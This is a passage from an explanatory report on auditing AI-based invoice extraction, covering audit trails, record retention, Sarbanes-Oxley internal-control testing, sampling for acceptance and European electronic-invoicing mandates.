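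Image clean-up can also change a page before extraction. A program that removes specks may remove a decimal point, and one that trims the margins may cut off a digit. The BSI allows clean-up only to make a page more legible. Staff must log it, check the result and keep the earlier scan until they have done so.

Generative enhancement, in which a model redraws a poor image, carries a similar risk in principle. The model has to supply detail that the scan lacks, so it could turn a smudged 6 into a sharp 8. Uber's system enhances poor scans before it reads them, though Uber doesn't say how. A company that uses any kind of enhancement should show reviewers the original scan. It can also extract important amounts from both the original and the enhanced image and send any differences to a person.

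### What the audit trail should contain

An audit trail lets someone trace a posted figure back to its document and find every change on the way. Suppose Lindner's invoice reaches the buyer on paper and the scan is accurate, but the model misreads the total as 686.00. A clerk corrects it, and the buyer posts 696.00. The trail should contain these records:

| Record | Entry for Lindner's total |
|---|---|
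| Original file and its hash | PDF from the office scanner, 5 November 2026, 09:12, with the scanner's model, software version and compression setting |
| Derived image | Straightened copy with its own hash, and the program and settings that made it |
| Model and prompt version | Exact model version and settings, prompt 14, schema 6 |
| Raw output | "686.00" |
| Source location | Page 1, coordinates of a box on the straightened copy |
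| Confidence score | 0.93, with a review threshold of 0.95 |
| Rule results | Net plus VAT is 696.00, so the total fails by 10.00 |
| Human edit | Anna Huber, 5 November 2026, 10:42, changed 686.00 to 696.00 after checking the paper |
| Posted entry | 696.00 owed to Lindner, with the entry number and the hash of the original file |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. If anyone changes the file, recalculating the hash gives a different result. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was first calculated. An altered Xerox scan would pass this check, because the scanner changed the digits before the file existed. Someone who can replace both the file and the stored hash can also hide a change, so the company should keep the hashes in a separate system. For documents that need stronger protection, the BSI recommends electronic signatures,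 seals or timestamps.

The scanner details matter if a fault is discovered years later. In 2013, a company that had recorded the machine and compression setting for each scan could have listed the files at risk. The BSI recommends a "transfer note" for each scan that records these technical details, who made the scan and when, anything unusual, and the result of the quality check. It also recommends logging changes to critical settings.

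The system should save the raw output before any program converts it. If conversion turns "1.200" into 1.2, the saved text shows that the model copied the page correctly. Coordinates need a similar precaution. Straightening or cropping a page moves everything on it, so a box is useful only if the trail also identifies the image it belongs to. (The box may still be imprecise, as the tests by LlamaIndex showed.)

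The audit trail should include the checks that passed, with the tolerance in force at the time. Otherwise, an auditor can't tell whether a check passed or never ran. For the same reason, the trail needs the confidence threshold as well as the score. When a person edits a value, the system should add a new record and keep the old one.

Now suppose the ledger shows 896.00 instead. The auditor looks for the earliest record that contains the 8:

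- If it is in the scan but not on the paper, the scanner changed it.
- If it first appears in the straightened copy, the clean-up software is at fault.
- If both images show 696.00 and the raw output has 896.00, the model misread the page.
- If the raw output is right, a conversion program, a person or the posting software made the change, and the later records show which.

If the buyer has destroyed the paper original, the auditor can't tell a scanner fault from an error by Lindner without asking Lindner for its copy.

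### Why rerunning the model proves little

If an auditor sends the page again to a model hosted by a provider, the answer may be different. The provider may have changed or withdrawn that version, and models often choose between possible outputs partly at random. Even with the random choice switched off, differences in how the provider's computers process requests can change the result. A company that runs its own model can keep the same version and settings, so a second run is more likely to match the first.

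Getting the same answer from a rerun doesn't prove that the first one was right, either. The WorkCentre 7535 repeated its errors in every run, and Jin and colleagues found that language models often repeat theirs when reading invoices. The stored raw output is therefore the best evidence of what the model originally returned, since a rerun mainly tests how the system behaves now.

A model's explanation of its own answer is also unreliable. The model might write that it took the total from the line marked "Total EUR", but it could generate that sentence even if the number came from somewhere else. At least one model-written explanation in SAP's study was wrong. The auditor can save the explanation as a clue, but should check whether the number appears at the source location.

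### Keeping the evidence and deleting it

Section 257 of Germany's Commercial Code requires businesses to keep accounting vouchers, including invoices, for eight years. In Austria, section 132 of the Federal Fiscal Code requires seven years. Both periods start at the end of a calendar year, so a buyer in Germany would normally keep Lindner's November 2026 invoice until the end of 2034, and a buyer in Austria until the end of 2033. An open tax case can extend either period.

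These laws don't always require paper. The Bundesarchiv notes that the German code lets businesses replace paper records with scans, except for annual accounts and opening balance sheets. A buyer could therefore destroy a paper invoice after checking the scan, but it may want to keep its largest invoices on paper because a dispute over one digit would cost far more than storage.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it for the purpose it was collected for. An invoice may contain a sole trader's bank account or a patient's name, and the audit trail records which employee changed what. A legal duty to keep the invoice justifies storing it for the full period, but doesn't automatically cover every working copy. The BSI suggests using pseudonyms for the people who make scans, so that the company can identify them in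 a dispute without showing their names to everyone who opens the file.

For highly confidential documents, the BSI's 2020 specification requires organisations to delete intermediate results, including raw scans, but an auditor would like to have every image. A company could reduce this conflict by making the untouched scan the permanent record and deleting the cleaned-up copies, while keeping their hashes, the program version and the settings. If the clean-up program always produces the same result from the same input, an auditor can recreate a deleted copy and check it against the hash. This may not work for generative enhancement, which can give a different image each time.

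When the retention period ends, the company has to delete the PDF, the raw output, the edit log, backups and any copy that the model's provider still holds, because each can contain every name and bank account number on the invoice.

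## Internal control law: Sarbanes-Oxley applied to automated extraction

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies that file annual reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to assess each year whether their procedures would prevent errors in their accounts or catch them in time. Congress passed the act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 doesn't mention AI, but it covers software that reads invoices if the figures end up in the company's accounts.

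### What section 404 requires

An internal control is a procedure that prevents errors or fraud in a company's accounts, or finds and corrects them. Section 404, in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced Financial Disclosures*, requires management to state in each annual report that it is responsible for adequate controls over financial reporting, and to assess how effective those controls were at the end of the fiscal year. The company's auditor must then examine that assessment and report on it, a step known as attestation.

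Smaller companies and many recently listed ones need only management's own assessment of their internal controls. In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting many more from auditor attestation. Only the largest category of companies would still need it, and the minimum value of publicly held shares for that category would rise from $700 million to $2 billion (Ho, *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*). The SEC estimates that 19.2% of about 6,000 companies would still need attestation, though they account for 93.5% of the value of publicly held shares (Hunton, *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*).

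Georgiev (2026), a law professor, supports simpler categories but objects to making exemption the default for about 81% of companies. According to Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026), exempt companies would still have to assess their controls, and auditors would still have to understand them when auditing the accounts. But no outsider would have to give an opinion on whether the controls around an invoice system work.

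Section 404 leaves the choice of controls to the company. Most companies organise them using a 2013 framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group funded by five accounting and auditing associations. The framework has 17 principles in five components: control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. In accounts payable, the five components cover, in order, who is responsible for the extraction software, what could go wrong with it, which checks the company carries out, what records it keeps, and how it finds out that a check has stopped working.

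COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the framework to language models and similar systems. COSO released it on 23 February, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. For extraction, the COSO guidance recommends a named owner, human review of values with low confidence scores, two reviewers for each new document template, and regular comparisons with the source documents.

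Under COSO's definition, a company relies on AI if a manager approves a posting after seeing only the software's output. The company should then keep the prompt, settings and model version, along with evidence of how it chose samples and handled exceptions. If a person redoes the work for all items or a sample, the company isn't relying on the AI and may need less evidence. A clerk who approves Lindner's record without opening the PDF is therefore relying on the software, but could avoid this, at least for the total, by retyping it from the page.

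### Three levels of failure

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of these companies. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, its standard for audits of internal control, defines three terms:

- A deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control doesn't allow staff, in their normal work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time.
- A material weakness is a deficiency, or several together, that creates a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will get through. A misstatement is material if it is important enough to matter to investors.
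- A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to deserve the attention of the people who oversee the company's financial reporting.

If a company has even one material weakness, the auditor must give an adverse opinion on its controls. The severity of a weakness depends on what could go wrong, so a company can have a material weakness even if its accounts are correct.

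Suppose a company receives 120,000 invoices a year, averaging 700 each, and its auditor treats misstatements of 2 million or more as material. If its extraction software overstates 1% of the invoices by 100 each, the accounts are wrong by 120,000, far below that limit. But if the software ignores the decimal comma on one invoice for 30.000,00, it records 3 million instead of 30,000, and that error alone is material. An auditor will therefore worry more about rare, large errors than frequent, small ones, so the company could get a clean opinion on its controls and still lose money every month through small overpayments.

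Another control can reduce the severity of a deficiency if it is precise enough to catch a material error. In this example, a monthly comparison of spending with the budget would probably expose an extra 3 million, but not an extra 10,000 a month.

### One control, from risk to evidence

The table shows how a company could control the risk of a wrong total if its software posts most invoices without review.

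| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk | The software records a wrong total, which misstates purchases and debts. |
| Control | The software holds an invoice if the sums disagree, the invoice differs from the purchase order, the confidence score is too low or the order exceeds 50,000. A clerk then retypes the total from the page. |
| Who performs it | The software applies the rules. A clerk who can't change the rules types the total. |
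| Evidence | The audit trail stores each rule's result, the typed total, the clerk's name and the time. |
| Test of design | The auditor follows one invoice from the email to the ledger, then runs copies with known errors through a test system. |
| Test of operation | The auditor picks invoices from different months, including some that the software didn't hold, and repeats the checks. |

A control has a design deficiency if it would fail even when everyone followed it. Suppose the company left out the comparison with the purchase order. If the software then dropped Lindner's cable trays and recalculated the totals, the sums would agree and nothing would stop the invoice. A control has a deficiency in operation if its design is sound but the clerk copies the extracted total into the box without looking at the page, or lacks the training to do the job.

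The PCAOB ranks tests of controls from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and repeating the control. Asking staff is never enough by itself. A log entry shows that a clerk clicked "approve", but the auditor has to read the source document to know whether the total was right.

Even that may not show whether the clerk would catch an error. If the auditor repeats 60 checks and the software had read all 60 totals correctly, there were no errors for the clerk to catch. Under the standard, an auditor can't infer that a control works from the absence of misstatements and must test it directly. One way is to plant errors in the review queue, as described earlier. The clerk doesn't have to catch every one, because the standard allows an effective control to fail sometimes.

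The people who set the rules should not also review the results. An employee with both permissions could clear a backlog in a minute by lowering the confidence threshold, and the software would then post hundreds of doubtful invoices. COSO recommends that several people approve any change to a threshold for automatic posting, and that the company check a sample of postings afterwards.

### Why a rule can be tested once

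The rule that net plus VAT must equal the total is a conventional automated control. If it accepts 696.00 for Lindner's invoice and rejects 686.00, it will do the same next year unless someone changes the program. The PCAOB therefore allows benchmarking, in which an auditor tests an automated control once and in later years can conclude that it still works without repeating the test.

The auditor can rely on an earlier test of an automated rule only if the company has effective controls over program changes, access and computer operations, and the auditor must keep testing those controls. The auditor must also verify that the rule hasn't changed and consider the data it depends on, such as a table of VAT rates. After some time, the auditor has to test the rule again to set a new baseline.

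The reasoning is much weaker for a language model. A model that reads one page correctly may misread the next, so a few test cases can't show how it will read other invoices. It may also give a different answer when it reads the same page again.

Vendor updates make it harder to rely on benchmarking for hosted commercial models. According to the PCAOB, benchmarking can be especially effective for purchased software when changes are unlikely, for example because the vendor doesn't let customers modify the source code. Customers can't modify a hosted model either, but the vendor can replace it without anyone at the company installing anything. COSO lists vendor changes, and model changes that bypass the company's approval process, among the causes of control deficiencies.

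Some providers offer dated model versions that stay the same until the provider withdraws them. Using one removes much of the problem, but the documents can still change. The standard gives the example of a control designed for a file with only positive amounts, which stops working when credits appear. Invoice software could fail in the same way if the company tested it only on bills and a supplier then sent a credit note. Recording a credit of 100.00 as a bill for 100.00 makes the accounts wrong by 200.00.

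An auditor can reasonably benchmark the fixed rules around a model, but should expect the company to keep testing the model's readings. Recent guidance from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' association, also separates AI from standard automation and discusses how the difference may affect an auditor's view of the risks (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). It covers both companies' use of AI in financial reporting or controls and auditors' own use (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Practice Aid Provides Guidance to Auditors on AI Use*).

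The AICPA also advises auditors to find out early how much a company's reporting depends on AI, including AI in other departments. One example is software that reads customers' purchase orders, since a misread quantity changes what the company ships and bills.

PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis has so far spoken in more general terms. He expects AI to make accounting stronger but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

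### What a provider's audit report leaves untested

When a company sends its invoices to an outside extraction service, the service can become part of the company's internal control. The company's auditor may then use a report from the provider's auditor, usually called a SOC 1 report in the United States. A type 1 report covers only the design of the provider's controls, while a type 2 report also covers tests of whether they operated effectively over a period.

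The period covered by the provider's report may not match the customer's fiscal year. If the report ends on 30 September and the fiscal year on 31 December, the report doesn't cover the last three months. The PCAOB requires further work when the gap is significant, starting with asking management whether it knows of any changes at the provider. Management may not know about a change if, for example, the provider switched models in November without telling customers.

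The scope can leave a larger gap. A typical report might cover who can change the provider's software and how the provider recovers from a failure, but it would not normally measure how accurately the service reads the customer's own invoices with the customer's prompt, schema and thresholds. If the provider uses another company's language model, the report may exclude that company's controls. Some vendors instead offer a SOC 2 report, which mainly covers areas such as security and privacy and isn't designed for audits of financial statements.

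Reports may also state that the provider's controls work only if customers carry out certain checks themselves. The auditor then has to find out whether the customer does.

The standard also lets the auditor test the customer's own checks on the provider, such as comparing the output with the source documents. For extraction, such checks often provide better evidence because they concern the values the company posts. The company can also run them without the provider's cooperation.

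### Sampling before acceptance

Before it accepts a system, a company can draw invoices at random, establish the correct values independently and count the invoices with an error in any important field. Suppose the software gets 1% of invoices wrong. The chance that 300 randomly chosen invoices contain no errors is

```
0.99^300 = 0.049
```

Software with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore pass this test less than one time in 20. That is why finding no errors in 300 documents supports an error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of documents. If the sample contains errors, the limit rises:

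| Errors found | Limit on the error rate from 300 documents | Documents needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

A test that allows no errors in 300 invoices often fails good software. A system that gets only 0.3% of invoices wrong would pass 41% of the time. Testing 773 invoices and allowing up to three errors would raise that to about 80%, with the same protection against a system that gets 1% wrong, but the company would have to check 473 more invoices.

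The company has to fix the sample size and the permitted number of errors before it starts. Suppose it plans to pass a system that makes no errors on 300 invoices, but extends the sample to 473 if it finds one error and passes the system if it finds no more. A system with a 1% error rate then has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%. Testing many prompts also makes it more likely that a poor one passes. If ten prompts each produce errors on 1% of invoices and the company tests each on a new sample of 300, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The company should test the winning prompt again on documents it hasn't used before.

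### Large amounts, new suppliers and scans

A random sample contains mostly ordinary invoices. Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month and sorts them into four groups. The last column shows the upper limit, at 95% confidence, on each group's error rate if the sample contains no errors.

| Group | Invoices a month | Expected number in a sample of 300 | Limit on the group's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
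| Ordinary PDFs | 8,800 | 264 | 1.1% |
| Scans | 800 | 24 | 12% |
| New suppliers | 300 | 9 | 28% |
| Over 50,000 | 100 | 3 | 63% |

If the software misread half of the large invoices and no others, its overall error rate would be only 0.5%. The sample would contain no errors about 22% of the time, and the company would then correctly conclude that the overall rate is below 1%. But it would have accepted software that misreads 50 of its largest invoices every month, which could easily be a material weakness.

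The groups therefore need separate samples. To support a limit of 1% for scans, the company needs to check about 300 scans, not 24. It receives only 300 invoices a month from new suppliers, so it could check all of them during the first month. It should keep checking every large invoice.

The groups should reflect the ways the software is likely to fail. A company with many foreign suppliers might add a group for invoices with decimal commas, and a haulier might add one for invoices longer than ten pages.

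### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the model, prompt, schema and settings that produced it. For example, changing the prompt so that the model treats commas as decimal separators may fix errors in reading Lindner's invoices but turn a US supplier's 1,200 into 1.2. COSO recommends managing prompts and thresholds like other critical system settings, with approvals, a version history and a way to restore the previous version.

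The company can retest more cheaply by running the old and new versions on the same stored invoices. If the outputs differ on 60 of 3,000 invoices, people need to check only those 60 to see what the change improved or made worse. At the prices in LlamaIndex's July test, processing 3,000 two-page invoices would cost about $70 with Gemini or $500 with LlamaExtract. This comparison can't reveal errors that both versions make, so the company still needs a random sample to estimate the error rate.

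A vendor may also change a model without telling the company. To detect this, the company can process a fixed set of 300 old invoices every week and compare the results with the correct values. If an update causes a new error on 1% of invoices, a randomly chosen set of this size has a 95% chance of including at least one affected invoice. Results may vary a little between runs even without an update, so the company first has to measure how much they normally vary.

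COSO also suggests watching for shifts in confidence scores. A shift is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether accuracy has changed. If the software used to send 20% of invoices to review and a new version sends 12%, the new version may extract data more accurately, or it may assign higher confidence scores to the same mistakes.

The less often a company tests its extraction software, the more documents a bad update can affect before anyone notices. In one of COSO's example cases, a legal department finds through quarterly monitoring that a vendor's OCR update has made contract extraction worse, and the team restores the old version within 24 hours. With quarterly checks, though, the update could have been in use for almost three months before it was found. A company that processes 10,000 invoices a month might then have to recheck nearly 30,000.

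Under section 404, management assesses its controls as of the last day of the fiscal year. If a company replaces its model in mid-December, its summer tests were done on a system it no longer uses. The remaining two weeks would still provide about 5,000 invoices to sample, but a quarterly accuracy review might not take place before the year ends. Postponing optional changes until January is therefore safer, though the company may have no choice if its vendor withdraws the old version.

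### Is the model or the process at fault?

Accountants disagree about why AI in accounts payable is hard to audit. COSO emphasises the technology, warning that opaque reasoning makes a model hard to validate, that outputs can be wrong but look plausible, and that performance can drift. Barbera (2026), in *The AP audit problem starts before the AI*, argues that most such systems fail an audit because nobody can audit a process that the company hasn't defined.

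Lindner's two possible due dates, one printed on the invoice and one based on the contract, support Barbera. An auditor can't say whether the software is right if the company has never decided which date to record. Somerset's duplicate payments also support him, because staff had bypassed the normal process.

But some failures are not caused by an undefined process. For example, no policy document would prevent a model from altering a printed amount to make the sum agree.

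A company can separate the two causes by having two experienced clerks independently process the same 100 invoices using its written rules. If the clerks disagree for any reason other than a typing error, the rules are unclear. The software is probably at fault when its answer differs from one the clerks agree on. If the clerks disagree about the correct ledger account on eight invoices, the company can't yet show that its software codes 99% of invoices correctly, because it has no agreed answer for 8% of them.

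Barbera's explanation is therefore strongest for ledger codes, due dates and exceptions to the approval rules, which all depend on company decisions. For values the software only copies, such as the total or the IBAN, the model and the quality of the document are more likely causes of errors. In either case, it is sensible to write down the rules first, because the company needs them to score a test.

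### British and EU rules

Britain has no full equivalent of section 404. Under the Financial Reporting Council's (FRC's) UK Corporate Governance Code, boards should declare whether their material controls were effective at the end of the financial year, for years beginning on or after 1 January 2026. A company may depart from the code if it explains why, and its auditor doesn't have to attest to the declaration. The FRC's June 2025 guidance on AI covers the tools auditors use and how they document them, so it is only indirectly useful to a company testing its own invoice software.

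The EU's AI Act has little bearing on ordinary invoice reading. Its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to those classed as high-risk, such as software that selects job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Invoice reading isn't on the high-risk list, and the 2026 amendments did not add it. Even in the listed areas, the act generally exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task and don't profile people. Its preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which fairly describes invoice extraction.

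The classification can change if the company uses the same technology for another purpose. Software that reads payslips and then scores loan applicants could be high-risk, and so could an AI system that monitors accounts payable clerks and rates their performance by the errors they miss.

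## Invoices sent as data: Europe's electronic invoicing rules

Many of the errors described so far arise because software has to work out which number on a page is the quantity and which is the price. A supplier can avoid this by sending the invoice as a file of named fields, which the buyer's accounting software copies directly into its records. Italy, Belgium, Poland and France already require at least some companies to invoice each other this way, and Germany will begin requiring it in January 2027.

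### The Lindner invoice as named fields

EN 16931, the European standard for electronic invoices, gives each piece of information on an invoice a definition and a code. iTeh's *EN 16931-1:2026* (2026), a standards seller's summary of the new edition, explains that it covers only the data that legal compliance and trade between companies require, and that it leaves the technology open. UBL is one file format that can carry the fields. In UBL, Lindner's lamp quantity, lamp price and invoice total look like this:

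```
<cbc:InvoicedQuantity unitCode="H87">12</cbc:InvoicedQuantity>
<cbc:PriceAmount currencyID="EUR">40.00</cbc:PriceAmount>
<cbc:TaxInclusiveAmount currencyID="EUR">696.00</cbc:TaxInclusiveAmount>
```

The standard's codes for these and some related values are:

| Value | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2026-0417 | BT-1 | Invoice number |
| EUR | BT-5 | Currency |
| 12 | BT-129 | Invoiced quantity |
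| H87 | BT-130 | Unit of measure, here "piece" |
| 40.00 | BT-146 | Item net price |
| 480.00 | BT-131 | Line net amount |
| 696.00 | BT-112 | Total with VAT |

The buyer's software finds the price by its name, so the layout of Lindner's printed table no longer matters and 40.00 can't end up in the quantity field. The format also fixes the order of day, month and year and the decimal sign, so 03/11/2026 and 1.200 are no longer ambiguous. Unit prices no longer need a setting for net or gross, because Peppol, a network for exchanging such files, defines the item net price as the price without tax, after any discount on the item.

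The sender or the recipient can still introduce errors. If someone setting up Lindner's software linked its quantity column to the price field, every invoice would arrive with the two values swapped. That error is consistent, so one test invoice should expose it.

Companies may also use the same field differently. BEAst's *cbc:InvoicedQuantity*, part of a Swedish construction-industry specification, defines the quantity on a rental invoice as the number of days multiplied by the number of articles. Two lifts hired for five days are therefore invoiced as a quantity of 10 but listed as 2 on the delivery note. A three-way match that doesn't allow for this would stop a correct invoice.

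### The EU package and its dates

The EU adopted a reform of its VAT rules, VAT in the Digital Age, in March 2025. Since that April, member states have been able to make electronic invoicing compulsory for domestic trade without first asking the EU for an exemption. The European Commission's *Adoption of the VAT in the Digital Age package* (2025) gives the later dates:

- **1 July 2028:** new VAT duties begin for platforms that arrange short-term lets and passenger transport, along with simpler VAT registration for companies that sell in several countries.
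- **1 July 2030:** companies must report sales to businesses in other member states digitally, on the basis of electronic invoices.
- **1 January 2035:** countries that already had their own real-time reporting systems must bring them into line with the EU standard.

Lindner is based in Vienna. If it has no branch in any of the five countries below, their domestic rules don't require it to send electronic invoices to customers there. Many buyers will therefore keep receiving foreign invoices as PDFs until 2030.

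### Five countries at the end of 2026

| Country | Who must issue electronic invoices | How they travel |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Most companies since 2019, the smallest since 2024 | State exchange |
| Germany | Companies with turnover above €800,000 from January 2027, most others from 2028 | Any agreed route, including email |
| Belgium | Nearly all VAT-registered companies since January 2026 | Peppol |
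| Poland | The largest since February 2026, most others since April, the smallest from January 2027 | State system, KSeF |
| France | Large and mid-sized companies since September 2026, smaller ones from September 2027 | Private platforms registered by the state |

Italy has the longest experience, and its exchange handled about two billion invoices in 2019. The exchange checks each file before delivery and returns any that fail to the supplier, in which case the invoice legally hasn't been issued. The checks cover VAT numbers and repeated invoice numbers from the same supplier, so a second copy of invoice 2026-0417 would not reach the buyer through the exchange.

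German companies have had to be able to receive electronic invoices since January 2025. Until the end of 2026, suppliers may still send paper invoices, or PDFs if the customer agrees. Germany has no central system that invoices pass through, so the state has no count of invoices or rejections to compare with Italy's.

In Belgium, an emailed PDF no longer satisfies the invoicing rules for domestic trade between businesses (LookupTax, *E-invoicing in Belgium*). By the end of January 2026, 1,050,824 Belgian companies had registered on Peppol (sharedserviceslink, *Just over 1 month in and Belgium is smashing records*, 2026). That month, accountants complained of outages and of missing and duplicate invoices, and their association asked for at least three more days to file VAT returns (VATupdate, *Belgian Businesses Struggle with VAT Filings Due to E-Invoicing Issues*, 2026).

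The Belgian finance ministry promised not to penalise companies acting in good faith during the first three months (FPS Finance's *E-invoicing*). It did not extend this period, although it allowed more time for self-billing, in which the customer draws up the supplier's invoice (Deloitte's *E-invoicing in Belgium*).

Poland's KSeF is a central system for issuing, delivering and storing invoices. Companies with 2024 sales above 200 million zloty had to start using it on 1 February 2026, according to *Invoicing rules*, a notice from KDPW, the country's securities depository. By 10 a.m. the next day, the head of the tax administration reported that the system was stable and had handled about 720,000 invoices (Polskie Radio's *Poland's new e-invoice system launched without glitches, officials say* (2026)). Some users had trouble logging in, according to the Polish legal news site prawo.pl, cited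 in VATupdate's *Over 35 Million Invoices Issued in KSeF* (2026).

KSeF's total had reached 87.1 million invoices by late March, from more than 345,700 companies (VATupdate's *Poland's National e-Invoicing System Ready for April 1, 2026 Launch* (2026)). These figures count invoices that KSeF issued, so they don't show how many it rejected.

France started last. Its public accounts minister announced that companies had exchanged more than 1.5 million invoices, worth over €3 billion, in the first four days, and that nearly 70% of the four million businesses that had paid VAT the year before had chosen a platform (Lecourrier.vn's *Facturation électronique* (2026)). An executive at N2F, a software company, put the total at about 50 million invoices by late November, against a target of more than 3 billion (Ducellier (2026), in *Facture électronique*). If that target is annual, invoices were being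 exchanged at about 7% of the rate needed to meet it, partly because small firms don't yet have to issue electronic invoices.

French platforms were still rejecting some of each other's invoices in November, often because of wrong electronic addresses, though the incident rate was falling (Legouge, 2026, in *Facturation électronique*). In a parliamentary question of 1 September, *Mise en œuvre de la facturation électronique pour les entreprises*, Allemand asked the government to publish the rejection rates from its tests before the launch and a regular count of incidents afterwards.

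Most of the reported problems in Belgium and France concern delivery. A buyer who never receives an invoice pays late, as Somerset did when its staff couldn't find invoices in the system. A company that moves to electronic invoicing therefore has to watch for invoices that don't arrive, for example by listing goods it received several weeks ago but has no invoice for.

### What validation can test

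Software can test a file against the standard's validation rules before sending or accepting it. These rules require certain fields, limit others to fixed lists of codes and repeat most of the arithmetic checks described earlier. They check the sum of the lines, but Peppol adds the check that multiplies quantity by price.

| Fault in Lindner's file | Validation with Peppol's rules |
|---|---|
| No invoice number | Fails |
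| Currency given as "EURO" | Fails |
| Total of 686.00 with a net amount of 580.00 and VAT of 116.00 | Fails |
| Quantity and price swapped by Lindner's software | Passes |
| Lamps billed at 44.00, not the agreed 40.00, with every total recalculated | Passes |
| Five trays billed, four delivered | Passes |
| Another company's valid IBAN | Passes |

The last four faults involve facts outside the file, so the buyer still needs to check it against the purchase order, the goods receipt and the supplier master file. Automatic posting makes these checks more important, because a valid file may go straight into the accounts without a clerk to question an increase in the price of lamps.

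A state invoicing system doesn't guarantee that a supplier is genuine. Two months after launching KSeF, Poland was planning an easier way to report scam invoices in the system. In France, the deputy Laure Lavalette warned that many platforms open an account for anyone who enters a company's name, registration number and email address (Lavalette, in *Risques de l'obligation de facturation électronique pour les entreprises*). The government replied in April 2026 that it registers the platforms and that professional firms audit them every year, but it did not explain how a platform verifies who is opening an account.

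### Hybrid invoices

A hybrid invoice is a PDF with an embedded data file. The German version, ZUGFeRD, and the French one, Factur-X, are technically the same. People can read the page and software can read the data file, which suits a supplier whose customers include both large companies and sole traders. A buyer's system should look for the embedded file first, because a language model reading the page could misread values that the supplier has already provided as data.

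The two parts can differ. Suppose Lindner's page shows a total of 676.00 and the data shows 696.00. Under October 2024 guidance from Germany's finance ministry, the data takes precedence. Because the page differs, it can count as a second invoice, and Lindner could owe the VAT shown on both.

The disagreement also weakens human review. A clerk who sees 676.00 on the page may approve the invoice while the software pays 696.00. A thief could leave Lindner's IBAN on the page and put another in the data. The review screen should therefore display the embedded values. The buyer can also run extraction on the page and stop any invoice whose two versions differ, although misreadings will cause some false alarms.

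### What still arrives as pages

Even some domestic invoices still have to be read from the page. Belgium exempts companies established elsewhere, even if they have a Belgian VAT number, and provides a fallback for recipients who can't receive electronic invoices (KPMG's *E-invoicing VAT measures from 1 January 2026*). Small French suppliers may send PDFs until September 2027.

Companies may also process PDFs from suppliers who should have used a platform. *Facturation électronique* (2026), a French guide to the launch, tells buyers not to reject an invoice merely because it came by email or on paper. They can pay it and deduct the VAT if the transaction is real and the invoice has the necessary details. They may also ask the supplier to resend the invoice through a platform, but the guide warns that this can lead to double payment.

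Those duplicates are harder to catch if software misreads the invoice number on the emailed copy, as with 2026-O417, where the letter O replaces a zero. The guide recommends comparing the supplier, customer, date and amounts as well as the number, then marking one copy as the reference and the others as duplicates. When the numbers differ by only one character, the buyer should normally keep the one from the electronic invoice data.

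Receipts are another large group, since the standard isn't intended for sales to consumers and an employee's restaurant bill usually comes on paper. Old archives will also stay as scans unless someone has a reason to convert them. Even a fully electronic invoice may depend on an attached document. For example, a consultant's invoice could have a single line for 60 hours of work, with the timesheet attached as a PDF. The line can pass every validation rule even if the timesheet lists 50 hours.

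Purchase orders are probably the most important gap. Peppol has a format for them, but the mandates cover invoices, so Lindner's customer can keep emailing order 70381 as a PDF. If Lindner's software swaps the quantity and price when it reads the PDF, Lindner will send a valid electronic invoice for the wrong quantity, 40 lamps.

### Costs for small firms

In its factsheet *VAT in the Digital Age* (2025), the European accountants' federation, Accountancy Europe, expects the EU rules to be a challenge for many businesses, especially small ones. Complaints are sharper in France because the state had promised a free public portal and dropped it in October 2024. In a question in the Assemblée nationale, one deputy pointed out that EU law did not require France to make all businesses use electronic invoices, and accused the government of leaving them to private platforms that keep trying to sell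 to them.

In *Inquiétudes liées à la mise en oeuvre de la facturation électronique*, Jacques lists the costs that small firms and farmers fear, including software, platform fees and training, and adds that some rural areas have poor internet connections. The government answered in August 2026 that some platforms are free or very cheap, that small firms have an extra year before they must issue electronic invoices, and that they should save time on administration. Its reply on rural connections, that the platforms can all exchange data with each other, is weak because this doesn't help a farmer who can't get online.

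The state expects to gain much more than it spends. According to Allemand, budget documents put its costs at €267.7 million from 2021 to 2028, while the administration expects extra revenue to eventually reach €2 billion to €3 billion a year, notably from better VAT collection. Businesses have separate costs, and Allemand asked the government to estimate them. If each of the nearly ten million businesses affected spent an assumed €100 a year, the total would be about €1 billion, or half the lower revenue estimate.

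Deputies voted on 3 November to exempt small firms, but the exemption was lost the next day when they rejected the budget that contained it (Legouge (2026), in *Ces entreprises ont failli échapper à la facturation électronique*). At the end of November, the Senate rejected a moratorium and an exemption for small invoices (Legouge (2026), in *Auto-entrepreneurs*).

### Who sees the transactions

An invoice reveals a company's customers and prices. Poland's KSeF keeps every invoice for ten years, according to Fiscal Solutions' *Poland launches first wave of mandatory KSeF B2B E-invoicing*. A bill before Belgium's parliament in November 2026 would create a narrower system. From 2028, both supplier and buyer would report selected data from each invoice soon after issuing or receiving it (EDICOM's *Belgium*).

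Supporters reply that honest companies gain from this access. VATupdate's *KSeF as a Shift Toward Preventive Tax Administration and Fewer Sanctions* (2026) summarises the Polish argument that if officials can spot risks in the data early, they need fewer inspections and can pay VAT refunds sooner. Checking whether inspections and refund times actually fall will take several years of figures.

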